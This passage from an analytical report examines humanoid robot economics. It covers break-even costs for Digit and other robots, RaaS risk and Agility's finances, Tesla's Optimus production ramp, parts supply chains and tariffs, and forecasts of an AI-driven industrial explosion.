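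Wages affect the cost comparison as much as speed does. The next table shows the speed at which Digit 5 and a hypothetical $25,000 robot would break even, with the cheaper robot's deployment and service charges reduced in proportion to its price. It again assumes 5,000 scheduled hours a year, 90% availability and one attendant for eight robots. The European and Chinese labour costs are round numbers for illustration, since pay varies a lot within both regions.

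| Labour cost per hour | Digit 5 | $25,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| $35 (high-wage Europe) | 66% of human speed | 22% |
| $30 (United States) | 75% | 23% |
| $15 (lower-wage Europe) | 136% | 32% |
| $6 (China) | 319% | 60% |

At Digit's price, a robot is hard to justify in China. A $25,000 robot could be worth buying there if it worked at 60% of human speed, somewhat above the 30 to 50% reported for UBTECH's Walker S2. In the United States it could pay off even if it were very slow, though new rules keep most new foreign models out. But the robots now selling for about $25,000 are mostly built for research and shows, and nobody has demonstrated that they can lift totes for 96 hours a week.

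Some tests suggest that robots can reach the necessary speeds. Apptronik's Apollo achieved 96% of the human rate in tests that included kitting (gathering items into sets), according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). If Apollo worked at that speed and leased for the same price as Digit, it would break even at about 70 hours a week. But the speed is only a test result, and there are no published figures for interventions or for Apollo's price.

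### The $10 to $25 an hour at Schaeffler

The best-known comparison with a real job comes from Schaeffler's plant in Cheraw, South Carolina, where an entry-level job pays $20 an hour. Agility put the cost of its Digit robot at $10 to $25 an hour in a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*. At the plant, Digit carries 25-pound baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor, taking about a minute per trip. It works two four-hour shifts a day, with a break to recharge.

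These hours are too few to reach the low end of the range. A leased Digit 5 working a single 40-hour-a-week shift costs $51 an hour. Reaching $25 would take 340 hours a month, and reaching $10 would take 850, which is more hours than there are in a month. Even a customer who bought the robot would have to run it for 8,000 of the year's 8,760 hours to reach $10. Agility may have charged less for the older robots at Schaeffler, or it may have been describing what it expects at larger sites.

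The range is also for an hour of robot time. If the robot works at 40% of human speed, the work a person does in an hour would cost $25 to $62.50. On the other hand, the $20 is only the worker's wage. Payroll taxes and benefits typically add 30 to 50%, judging by Sankar's figures, so the employer probably pays $26 to $30 an hour.

The cost of human support could easily outweigh these differences. According to Wilkins in *Call The Sitter*, an Agility contractor watched over the robot at Cheraw. If the contractor watched only one robot, that supervision alone could cost as much as the worker Digit replaced.

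Articles about Digit also mention $30 an hour, but as the cost of a human worker, not the price of the robot. The Robot Report quotes Agility's chief executive as aiming for Digit to pay for itself in under two years when compared with a worker at that cost.

### The cost of getting started

Before Digit can work at a new site, Agility's engineers map the building and then specify, for each task, what the robot will pick up, where it will find it and where it should put it. Agility charges $20,000 to $25,000 per robot for deployment and expects to spend about $15,000.

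The customer also has costs, because its staff may have to connect the robot to the warehouse's software, move equipment, put up barriers and change how people work around the station. If this work cost $100,000 for a whole site, then over a three-year contract it would add about $11,000 a year per robot for three robots, but only about $330 for a hundred. Small pilots therefore look more expensive per robot than large deployments would be.

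At a China Post centre in Shenzhen, six Robotera robots pick parcels out of a pile and put them on a conveyor. According to Huxiu, robots that had handled about 600 parcels an hour at Robotera's offices in Beijing at first managed only about 100 in Shenzhen. The light was dim and caused reflections, the parcels were more varied, and the robots sometimes lost their connection or stopped. Robotera's staff arrived in November 2025. They collected data and trained the model by day and watched the robots at night. The rate reached about 900 an hour in March 2026 and 1,200 by the end of May.

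People at the same centre average just over 1,000 parcels an hour, and the best manage about 1,200, which suggests that the robots' figure of 1,200 is the rate for one robot, not the whole group. It is the strongest result for humanoid speed in a live warehouse, and it took about six months of engineering to reach. If four engineers worked throughout, at $50,000 a year each, they would have cost $100,000, or about $17,000 per robot. By May, Robotera had more than 100 robots at over ten centres, so the engineering cost per robot would be far lower if most of what the engineers learned carried over. Robotera has not published its prices, its engineering costs or how often people have to intervene, so it's unclear whether the robots save China Post money.

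### A specialised machine on the same job

*Agility Robotics Is Going Public at $2.5 Billion*, a post on the blog Live in the Future, estimates that a humanoid costs $0.53 to $1.05 per tote moved and a purpose-built warehouse robot $0.035, which makes the humanoid 15 to 30 times as expensive. The blog is not an authoritative source, but its humanoid figure is plausible. A leased Digit that moved one tote a minute would cost about $0.29 per tote if it worked two ten-hour shifts a day, six days a week, and about $0.86 if it worked 40 hours a week.

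The specialised robot's cost of 3.5 cents per tote depends on a busy site. At the blog's price of $1,900 a month, the robot would have to move about 54,000 totes a month to reach that figure. At only 3,000 totes a month, each would cost 63 cents to move, which is within the humanoid's range. A humanoid could spread its cost by doing other jobs when there are no totes to move.

However, a leased Digit costs $107,000 a year with its deployment fee spread over five years, nearly as much as five of these specialised robots. To be cheaper than them, it would have to do at least five such jobs, at different times of day. If each job took a person eight hours a week, one full-time worker could do all five for $63,000 a year, less than one Digit or five specialised robots. To match the worker on cost, Digit would need jobs that take a person 68 hours a week in total, and it would have to work at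 56% of human speed or better to fit them into 120 hours.

Flexibility is also valuable when jobs change often. Suppose a fixed arm costs $24,000 a year to own and run, based on Chaddha and Minevich's example rate of $12 an hour. Suppose also that rebuilding its station for each new job costs $150,000. A purchased Digit costs $80,000 a year. If both work at the same speed and Digit can switch jobs for free, Digit is cheaper when the job changes at least once every 2.7 years. If the arm is twice as fast, the customer needs two Digits, which are cheaper only if the job changes at least once every 13 months or so.

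An AMR with an arm falls between these two. It can serve several stations, and on flat floors it avoids the cost of legs. For long-lasting, high-volume work, simpler machines are hard to beat on cost. A conveyor moves totes between two fixed points without gripping them. A fast unloader can cost less per box than a humanoid even if it costs much more per hour. An unloader that costs $60 an hour and moves 600 boxes an hour costs 10 cents per box, while a humanoid that costs $20 an hour and moves 100 boxes an hour costs 20 cents per box.

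GXO is a natural customer for flexible robots because it serves many companies whose goods and contracts change. Its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, also says in *GXO CEO* (Brady, 2026) that a quarter of warehouse staff leave each year and that "we can't find enough labor". A robot is worth more than the wage if the job would otherwise stay empty. Even so, after 45 humanoid pilots, GXO counted no humanoids in full production in August 2026, according to 钛媒体. That count evidently excludes Digit's paid work in Georgia.

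### Who bears the risk under RaaS?

A customer who buys a humanoid loses money if the robot breaks down early or a better model appears. Under robots-as-a-service (RaaS), the maker still owns the robot and takes on most of that risk. Agility, for example, has to finance and maintain each Digit, and find another customer for it if the first one leaves.

In return, leasing costs $135,000 more over five years than buying. At a 10% interest rate, about half of that is due to the customer paying later. The rest, roughly $14,000 a year, is what the customer pays to hand over the risk.

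The customer still bears the risk of not having enough work, because the monthly fee is the same whether the robot works one shift or three. Sankar argues that this risk passes to Agility when the contract ends, because a customer with only one shift may not renew after three years. Agility would then be left with a used robot that it had expected to rent out for five years.

Agility projects that each lease would pay back the robot's $150,000 in materials within 21 months, after service costs of about $1,250 a month. Over five years, a leased robot would bring in $295,000 more than it cost to build, install and service, compared with $160,000 for one that Agility sold.

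The service budget of $15,000 a year looks optimistic. It would pay for about 500 hours of an attendant's time at $30 an hour. A contractor who watched three robots on a single shift would cost about $20,000 a year per robot, before any repairs. If Agility has to provide that much help for long, most of the expected profit could disappear.

### What makers' accounts show

Agility's accounts are far from these projections. In 2025 it had net sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million. Its cost of goods sold was two and a half times its sales, so it lost money even before research and management costs. That cost includes factory overheads, which are spread over very few robots, so it doesn't show what each robot would cost at a higher volume.

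RaaS contributed almost nothing to Agility's 2025 sales. About 87% of those sales came from robots sold outright. Deployment and professional services, including any RaaS fees, brought in $213,349, enough to pay for one Digit for about 25 months at the new price. Nearly two-thirds of the year's sales were to related parties, including the investor who ordered the five robots.

In the first half of 2026, Agility's operations used $86.2 million in cash, and its revenue was 72% lower than a year earlier, when it had made about $500,000 from one-off robot sales.

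Agility told investors that Digit 5 would earn a product margin of about 50% under robots-as-a-service (RaaS) contracts, rising to 70% at 1,000 robots a year. These margins exclude research and management costs. Agility may also report less revenue from its contract for 1,000 robots than the headline value, because it must subtract the value of the customer's warrants.

Some robots already seem unlikely to last the assumed five years. In 2025 Agility wrote off $2.8 million from a category of equipment that consists mainly of deployed robots. Sankar thinks these were probably older Digits retired early, though the filing does not identify the equipment. Under RaaS, Agility bears that loss.

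## How fast can humanoids be built?

Robot makers have built or planned far more factory capacity for humanoids than they use. Tesla has installed most of a production line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million Optimus robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. In August 2026 it was reportedly building several hundred a week, less than 5% of that rate. To reach the full rate, Tesla has to double its output about five more times, and so do the suppliers of its motors, gears and chips.

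### Tesla's line at Fremont

Even an established factory can produce far less than its capacity. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that "Installed capacity ≠ current production rate". Tesla lists capacity for more than 125,000 Cybertrucks a year. In the second quarter of 2026, it built 8,822 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y, a rate of about 35,000 a year. The Cybertruck line therefore ran at less than 30% of its capacity. The likely reason is weak demand, which could also leave a robot factory idle.

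Tesla stopped building the Model S and Model X at Fremont in early May, and in July it still listed the Optimus line there as under construction. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that by the earnings call on 21 October, Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of the line and started production. Tesla therefore replaced most of a car line with a robot line in less than six months, which supports the idea that car factories can be converted quickly. But Elon Musk said in October that the full production rate was "a year, maybe longer" away, and in December he pointed to the fourth quarter of 2027 for large-scale production, according to *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (EconoTimes, 2026).

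Tesla's October update calls its Optimus line an "Early Ramp" but gives neither an annual capacity nor a production rate, as EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) points out. The only output figures come from The Information's unnamed sources, who, in Lambert's summary, put production at a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. Managers want a line that can make more than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026.

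Most of these robots stay inside Tesla for testing and training. At 500 a week, Tesla would need its entire output for 20 to 40 weeks to supply the 10,000 to 20,000 robots planned for the Optimus Academy. Tesla may already be building humanoids about as fast as AgiBot, the market leader, which shipped roughly 370 a week to customers in the first half of 2026. Tesla is not yet delivering robots to customers, so shipment counts leave out the ones it builds.

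### From several hundred to 20,000 a week

The number of doublings between a weekly output *r* and the target is

*d* = log₂(20,000 / *r*)

"Several hundred" could mean anything from 300 to 900, so Tesla is between 4.5 and 6 doublings away. Output grew about tenfold between the second quarter and August, or just over three doublings in roughly three months. If that pace had continued, Tesla would reach the full rate early in 2027. Its managers' target for the end of 2026 implies much slower growth:

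| Output per week in August 2026 | Doublings to 20,000 | Time per doubling, if output is 1,000 in December | 20,000 a week at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.1 | 2.3 months | October 2027 |
| 500 | 5.3 | 4 months | May 2028 |
| 700 | 4.8 | 7.8 months | October 2029 |

Only the first row fits Musk's date. But growth may not be steady. On Tesla's July earnings call, Musk said that production would follow an S-curve with a long, flat start, because every part of the robot is new. Slow production in 2026 would therefore not rule out fast production in 2027.

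To make 20,000 robots a week, a line that runs around the clock has to finish one every 30 seconds, compared with one every 20 minutes at 500 a week. Musk says that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that the scarcest one limits how fast the robots can be built, 易 reports. If one part in 100,000 is faulty, about 10% of the robots contain a fault, and Tesla would have to repair 1,900 a week when making 20,000, compared with 200 if one part in a million is faulty. The Information's sources said that some suppliers could not maintain quality at higher volumes.

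Manual assembly is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. Each week, a factory making 20,000 robots would need workers to fit about 4 million screws and other small parts in the hands and forearms. At 10 seconds per part, this would take about 280 full-time workers, which a company of Tesla's size could easily hire. Misaligned parts and unreliable gears are harder to fix by adding staff.

Tesla is also building a factory in Texas for the next version, Optimus 4. Musk described the factory's target of 10 million robots a year as aspirational and "insanely difficult". In October Tesla lowered its planned investment for 2026 from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion, without naming the projects affected. It also told investors not to expect large Optimus sales in 2027.

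### Other makers' factories

Most other makers plan much smaller factories. Agility stated its factory capacity in 2023, Figure did so in March 2025, UBTECH in late 2025, and Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, in January 2026.

| Maker | Stated capacity, robots a year | Known output |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 1,000,000 (design of the Fremont line) | Several hundred a week in August 2026 |
| Hyundai (Boston Dynamics) | 30,000 by 2028 | Not disclosed |
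| Figure | 12,000 | At most a few hundred shipped in 2025 |
| Agility | 10,000 | About ten of the new Digit 5 |
| UBTECH | 5,000 in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 | 750–1,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 |
| AgiBot | No figure | 8,400–9,700 shipped in the first half of 2026 |
| Unitree | No figure | 5,000–7,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 |

The American companies' capacity figures are the least informative. Agility's largest order is for 1,000 robots over three years, which its factory could complete in five or six weeks at the stated rate. Even the output figures need checking. Stanciuc's figure of a few hundred Agility robots shipped in 2025 is hard to reconcile with the company's outright sales of about $1.6 million that year. Those sales would pay for seven or eight robots at the $210,000 each that Agility charged in a later order.

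According to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), AgiBot "achieved production of 15,000 humanoid robots" in June. This is almost certainly the total since the company was founded, not one month's output, because AgiBot shipped about 5,100 robots in 2025 and up to 9,700 in the first half of 2026.

According to the same article, AgiBot expects to ship 40,000 to 50,000 units in 2026. That is very unlikely if "units" means humanoids. Counterpoint counted about 16,000 shipments by all makers in the third quarter. Even if AgiBot had shipped all of them, it would still have to ship more than 14,000 in the fourth quarter.

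AgiBot has shown that it can build thousands of robots, but putting them to work takes additional time. It says its first factory workstation took about four months to put into operation, and each copy takes one or two weeks. If so, AgiBot can repeat a job that already works much faster than it can set up a new kind of job.

### What goes into a humanoid

A humanoid's joints account for much of its cost. In a rotary joint, such as a shoulder, an electric motor turns a gearbox. In a linear joint, which some designs use for knees and elbows, the motor turns a roller screw, a threaded shaft surrounded by small threaded rollers that convert rotation into a push or pull. The rollers share the load, so the screw withstands more force than an ordinary one of the same size, but all of its threads need very precise grinding.

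| Part | Leading makers | How scarce? |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Many, especially in China | Plentiful, apart from their magnets |
| Gear reducers | Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco (Japan), Leaderdrive (China) | Tight for the most precise types |
| Roller screws | Schaeffler (Germany), Rollvis (Switzerland), newer Chinese firms | Probably the tightest mechanical part |
| Bearings | SKF (Sweden), Schaeffler, NSK (Japan), Chinese firms | Common types plentiful, thin precise ones less so |
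| Magnets | China makes about 90% | Enough material, but exports can need a licence |
| Sensors | Chinese, Japanese and American firms | Cameras plentiful, durable touch sensors scarce |
| AI chips and memory | NVIDIA and Tesla (design), TSMC and Samsung (manufacture), Micron (memory) | Memory very tight in 2026 |
| Batteries | Chinese, Korean and Japanese firms | Small demand compared with cars |

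Roller screws are a problem because few industries needed them in large numbers before. If a robot has 14 linear joints, building a million robots a year would take 14 million screws. Expanding production takes precise grinding machines, which are also in limited supply. *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026) reports that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it used in 2025. Sun found no American company confirmed to build grinders for small-toothed gears in volume. An American robot maker that moved gear production home could therefore still depend on foreign machines.

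Batteries are much less of a constraint. If each robot carried 2.3 kilowatt-hours, like the Figure 03, building a million a year would take 2.3 gigawatt-hours of batteries, less than 6% of the capacity Tesla lists for its battery-cell factory in Texas. Tesla says battery packs limit its car production, so the robots would compete with cars for batteries, but they would need only a small share of the supply.

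Chips could be a bigger problem. Musk told investors in July that without Tesla's planned Terafab chip factory, the company "won't have enough AI chips" to scale Optimus. He also thanked Micron for reserving memory for Tesla at a time of "pretty insane pricing". Musk was promoting Terafab, but robots do compete for memory with data centres, whose owners can pay more.

#### Dependence on China

Stanciuc reports that more than half of the hundred key suppliers of parts such as reducers, motors and 3D-vision sensors are Chinese. This count doesn't show how much those companies produce or how easily a buyer could replace them. In 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for an Optimus cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. An American maker can therefore probably avoid Chinese parts, but its parts would cost nearly three times as much.

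Musk says Optimus has no existing supply chain. This could be true despite China's lead, since suppliers may make thousands of reducers or motors but not the custom ones Tesla has designed. Tesla makes many of the parts itself, while suppliers build its circuit boards and moulded metal components. Making a part in-house gives Tesla more control over the design, but Tesla then has to solve each production problem itself.

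### Wright's law

Makers expect costs to fall as they build more robots. Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described in 1936, states that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative output doubles. If a robot costs *C*(*m*) when the maker has built *m* of them, the cost after *n* is

*C*(*n*) = *C*(*m*) × (1 − *L*)^*d*, where *d* = log₂(*n*/*m*)

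and *L* is the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling.

Suppose a humanoid costs $100,000 to build once 1,000 have been made, and the learning rate is 20%. The cost falls to $80,000 after 2,000 robots and $64,000 after 4,000. After ten doublings, the total is about a million robots and each costs about $10,700, close to the $10,000 that Todd suggests for robots from converted car factories.

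The result depends enormously on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Robots needed to reach $10,000 each |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 billion |
| 15% | 18 million |
| 20% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 260,000 |
| 30% | 88,000 |

Nobody yet knows the rate for humanoids. Researchers need years of cost data on comparable products to measure it, but the average price of a humanoid has risen and fallen with the mix of large and small models. Prices are also a poor guide to costs when makers sell at a loss to win customers.

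Some costs barely fall as humanoid production grows. Motors, batteries and memory chips already go into cars, phones and computers in huge numbers, so a million robots would add little to the parts makers' experience. If such parts made up a fixed $8,000 of the $100,000 robot's cost and the rest followed the 20% rate, reaching $10,000 would take about 150 million robots instead of 1.3 million.

Redesigns can also interrupt this learning, because a maker that replaces its robots' hands and gearboxes every year loses part of what its workers and suppliers learned from making the old ones. Total output also takes longer to double once a factory reaches full capacity. A line that has built a million robots and continues at a million a year doubles its total in one year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that four.

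Wright's law also covers only the cost of building the robot, not the cost of servicing it, deploying it and paying attendants. Cheaper robots help most where those other costs are already low.

### State support and overcapacity in China

China's government has helped humanoid makers grow by funding research, buying robots for training centres and encouraging investors. In March 2025 it announced a state-backed venture fund for robotics, AI and other advanced technology, which it expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over 20 years. By early 2026, China was receiving close to half of the world's venture funding for humanoids, according to Stanciuc.

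The Chinese government worries that the country has too many humanoid makers. In November 2025 its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said that China had more than 150 humanoid companies and warned that a flood of very similar products could crowd out research. Excess capacity is another risk. If UBTECH has built the capacity it planned for 2026, its figures show that it used less than half of it in the first six months.

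Overcapacity is bad for investors, but if robots suddenly became much more capable, Chinese factories could use it to raise output within months, as long as the new robots used similar parts. Limited factory space is therefore a weaker objection to the rapid-conversion claim in China than in the United States, where most makers have built fewer than a thousand robots.

### Magnets, tariffs and bans

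A strong, compact motor needs magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Many of these magnets also contain a little dysprosium or terbium, rare metals that help them stay strong when hot. In April 2025, China began to require export licences for these two metals, five others, and magnets that contain them. Musk said that month that the rule was affecting Optimus and that China wanted assurances the magnets would not be used in weapons.

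If each robot used 3 kilograms of magnets, building a million robots a year would take 3,000 tonnes, or roughly 1% of world production. Tesla could get enough magnets at that scale, but a delayed export licence could still stop production. Makers can reduce this risk by stockpiling magnets, buying from the few producers outside China, or designing motors that run cooler and need no dysprosium.

The US is moving towards restricting Chinese robots. Its rules on radio equipment already keep out most new foreign-built models. On 28 October 2026, President Trump also accepted a Commerce Department finding that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*). The finding came from an investigation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports on security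 grounds.

So far it has led to no new tariffs. Trump gave officials 180 days, until 26 April 2027, to negotiate with trading partners, and may consider tariffs or other measures afterwards. 凤凰网 reports that Section 232 has become more important to the administration because the Supreme Court struck down many of its earlier tariffs in 2026. Officials had chosen talks over immediate tariffs for wind turbines and aircraft, so a tariff on robots is far from certain.

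Boston Dynamics' head of policy, Brendan Schulman, called the decision a strong sign that the government will support an American supply chain for robots, according to 商傳媒. The company would benefit from that support. Robert Little, a former robotics executive at the components maker Novanta, is more concerned about parts. He says American manufacturers most need help with sensors, actuators and precision gears.

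A broad tariff could make those gaps harder to close. The investigation covers computer-controlled machining centres, grinders, presses and industrial furnaces as well as finished robots. An American company that wanted to make its own gears or roller screws would need many of these machines. For the most precise ones, it would have to pay the tariff or wait for a domestic supplier.

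## Could better AI quickly become physical capacity?

Even if AI could suddenly control robots well enough to do most manual work, factories would probably need several years to build tens of millions of them. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that if this happened at the end of 2027, makers could plausibly be building 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, up from about 16,000 in 2025. That would be extremely fast growth for a complex machine. The estimate leaves out robots that help to build more robots, which the most aggressive forecasts depend on.

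### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar describe an "industrial explosion", a feedback loop in which robots build factories, the factories build more and better robots, and physical output grows faster and faster. They expect it to start after AI has begun to speed up its own development, and to run more slowly than that process. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model almost immediately, but making millions of humanoids would take years, even with a perfect design.

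In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People wear phones or other sensors, and an AI system watches the work, advises each person and reorganises the factory. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three rough gains:

- about 2× from bringing workers closer to the level of the best ones
- about 3× from running firms as well as the best ones
- about 2× from office workers moving into manual jobs

The product is 12, which they round to a tenfold rise in physical output. This stage doesn't require better robots, so it could come within a few years.

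A tenfold increase in output looks optimistic. Top firms are partly ahead because of their products, locations and equipment, which other firms can't copy by following advice, and producing ten times as much takes far more materials and machines. Warehouses would also gain less than many workplaces, because their workers already follow instructions from software on which item to fetch and where to put it. In Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee accepts that AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, but he doubts that people would put up with it.

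In the second stage, robots replace the workers, including those who make robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly the robots could double in number. One compares the value factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. For American manufacturers in 2022, these were about $2.6 trillion and $5.4 trillion (the paper prints both figures in billions, evidently by mistake). If all the added value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make the doubling two to four times as fast.

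The other method is to estimate how soon a robot would earn back what it cost to build. A $100,000 humanoid that worked day and night, at twice an average labourer's pace, would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years, because doubling in five months would require building new factories within weeks. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the paid engineers and managers. They call the paper a rough research note, and at one point it gives the initial doubling time as "a few years" instead.

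Today's robots would take much longer to pay for themselves. At 40% of human speed, Agility's Digit 5 would need about five and a half years.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines could double in number in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base this on living things, since rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling. Nobody has this technology, so the analogy is little evidence of how fast warehouse robots will scale in the next decade.

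### How much can a robot economy reinvest?

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses much more detailed data and also estimates a doubling time for output of roughly a year. The US government's input-output tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder uses these to calculate how fast the whole system could expand if machines did all the work. Output would still double in well under two years when construction time is included.

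A simplified version with a single industry shows why this is so much faster than today's growth:

*g* = *s* × *v* − *w*

Here *g* is the growth rate, *v* is the value that each dollar of capital adds in a year, *s* is the share of that value that goes into new capital, and *w* is the share of capital that wears out each year. The doubling time is 0.69/*g*. The 2022 manufacturing figures give *v* = 0.48. If 7% of capital wears out each year, the doubling times are:

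| Share reinvested | Capital as productive as in 2022 | Capital twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26 years | 5.7 years |
| 50% | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 100% | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |

Today's economy is close to the 26-year figure. People consume about four-fifths of output, and investors have little reason to build many more factories when they can't find workers for them. Robots would remove the shortage of workers, but a doubling time of a year also requires people to reinvest most of what the robots produce. Binder expects competition between companies and countries to drive that reinvestment.

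The change would speed up over time. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years.

### Ten doublings to 50 million

Makers had shipped more than 38,000 humanoids by September 2026, so about 50,000 is a reasonable round figure for the year. If annual output *Q* doubles every *T* years, then after *t* years it is

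*Q* = 50,000 × 2^(*t*/*T*)

If annual output of humanoids doubles every year, it would reach 1.6 million after five years, 25.6 million after nine and 51.2 million after ten, passing 50 million in 2036. Makers would have built about 100 million by then, nearly all of them in the last five years.

Faster growth means starting factories long before anyone needs them. If a factory takes *L* years to build, the capacity under construction at any moment has to be

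2^(*L*/*T*) − 1

times the capacity that already exists. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries.

| Doubling time | Time to pass 50 million a year | Capacity under construction, 8-month builds | Capacity under construction, 24-month builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 years | 0.3 × existing | 1 × existing |
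| 1 year | 10 years | 0.6 × | 3 × |
| 6 months | 5 years | 1.5 × | 15 × |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 5 × | 255 × |
| 1 month | 10 months | 255 × | 17 million × |

Doubling every two years would require steady demand but nothing unusual, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all grown about that fast. For yearly doubling, customers would have to find work for twice as many new robots every year for a decade, and suppliers would have to expand greatly. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current output of precision gear reducers could supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. With yearly doubling, humanoid production would pass that limit in 2030 and need 100 times as many reducers by 2036.

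Humanoid production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, but it started from a few hundred robots, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Continuing at that pace would require investors to pay for enormous factories before most robots had proved useful. Doubling every three months would be too fast to achieve with new factories alone, so companies and their suppliers would also have to convert existing ones. Monthly doubling would require whole supply chains to copy themselves in weeks, which no current technology can do.

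Spare capacity makes the first few doublings easier. If Tesla's Fremont line reached its design rate of a million robots a year, it could cover more than four doublings by itself.

#### What if growth speeds up?

The doubling time could also shorten as makers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. They have no trustworthy data for robots, so they base this range on other industries. If it takes *k* doublings, and the first would take *T*₀ years at the initial growth rate, the time needed for *d* doublings is

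*t* = *T*₀ × (*k* / 0.69) × (1 − 2^(−*d*/*k*))

Starting from a doubling time of one year, ten doublings would take 5.4 years if *k* is 5, 3.9 years if *k* is 3, and 1.4 years if *k* is 1. But with *k* at 3, output would be doubling about every five weeks by the end, and the formula gives infinitely many robots after 4.3 years, so it must break down at some point. Cheaper robots speed up growth only if companies can also build factories, power plants and parts suppliers faster.

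### How fast could car factories switch?

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, describes one way this could happen. In 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones where an AI system plans production and the government waives most rules. Displaced office workers move there to build factories, and the AI gives them detailed instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month. The zones' economies would double in about a year on their own, and trade with the rest of the economy makes them grow faster.

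If those robots were all humanoids, production would have to rise almost 190-fold from its level in the third quarter of 2026, doubling about every 3.7 months. But the scenario doesn't limit them to humanoids, and manufacturers already built about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025.

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that *AI 2027* shows roughly their most likely outcome, while its authors' median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo's best guess moved from 2027 to about 2028 soon after publication. Later AGI would delay the robot economy without changing how fast it grew once it began.

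Todd's estimate for car factories is the boldest, at a billion robots a year within five years. Output would have to double more than 14 times from 50,000 a year, or about once every four months. Todd says it could also take much longer, and guesses that superintelligence would make the expansion 2 to 10 times as fast as past ones.

In a comment on the article by Todd, Kokotajlo compares scaling up robot production with combat-aircraft production in the Second World War, which grew about tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. Kokotajlo's "wild guess" is that robot production could grow tenfold a year at first. Two such years followed by yearly doubling would raise output from 50,000 to 50 million in a little over five years.

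Denain and Rivière's wartime growth rates are lower. American fighter production multiplied by 2.8 a year after mobilisation. Synthetic rubber, the fastest case in their comparison, multiplied by 4.65, less than half of Kokotajlo's rate. A robot that could replace most manual labour might attract more money than any wartime product, but companies couldn't order entire industries to switch production as wartime governments did.

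Converting car factory buildings to make robots would be fairly quick. Ford switched its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. The output of a converted plant is less clear, but Denain and Rivière estimate from Agility's factory plans that it could make about as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes cars. Carmakers build roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so converting all their plants would yield closer to 100 million robots a year than a billion.

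Tesla's plans support Todd's argument more. At Agility's output per unit of floor space, making a million robots a year would take about two plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Tesla expects to make that many on a single line, though the line is still far below that rate.

Parts are likely to run short before factory space does. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, which limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Complicated hands would lower those numbers because they need many more reducers.

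The estimates depend heavily on what they assume about AI:

| Estimate | What drives growth | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Ordinary demand | 1.2 million humanoids in 2030 |
| Denain and Rivière | A leap in robot ability at the end of 2027 | 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5–10 million plausible |
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligent AI running special zones | A million robots of any kind a month by the end of 2028 |
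| Todd | Converted car factories | A billion robots a year within five years, or much later |

The Bank of America forecast, reported by Fortune (2026), starts from 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and assumes that number doubles about every 13 months. The starting figure is almost certainly too high, since makers would have to ship more than 50,000 in the last quarter to reach it.

### The tasks left to people

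The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy gradually, even if its capabilities keep improving fast. In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, they divide the path from invention to economic effect into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They think an AI system could improve its own design without removing any of these outside limits.

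The stages can also slow one another down. Narayanan argues in slides for the World Bank that AI now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows invention. Robots are a clear example because developers want data from deployed robots, but customers want the robots to work before they deploy them.

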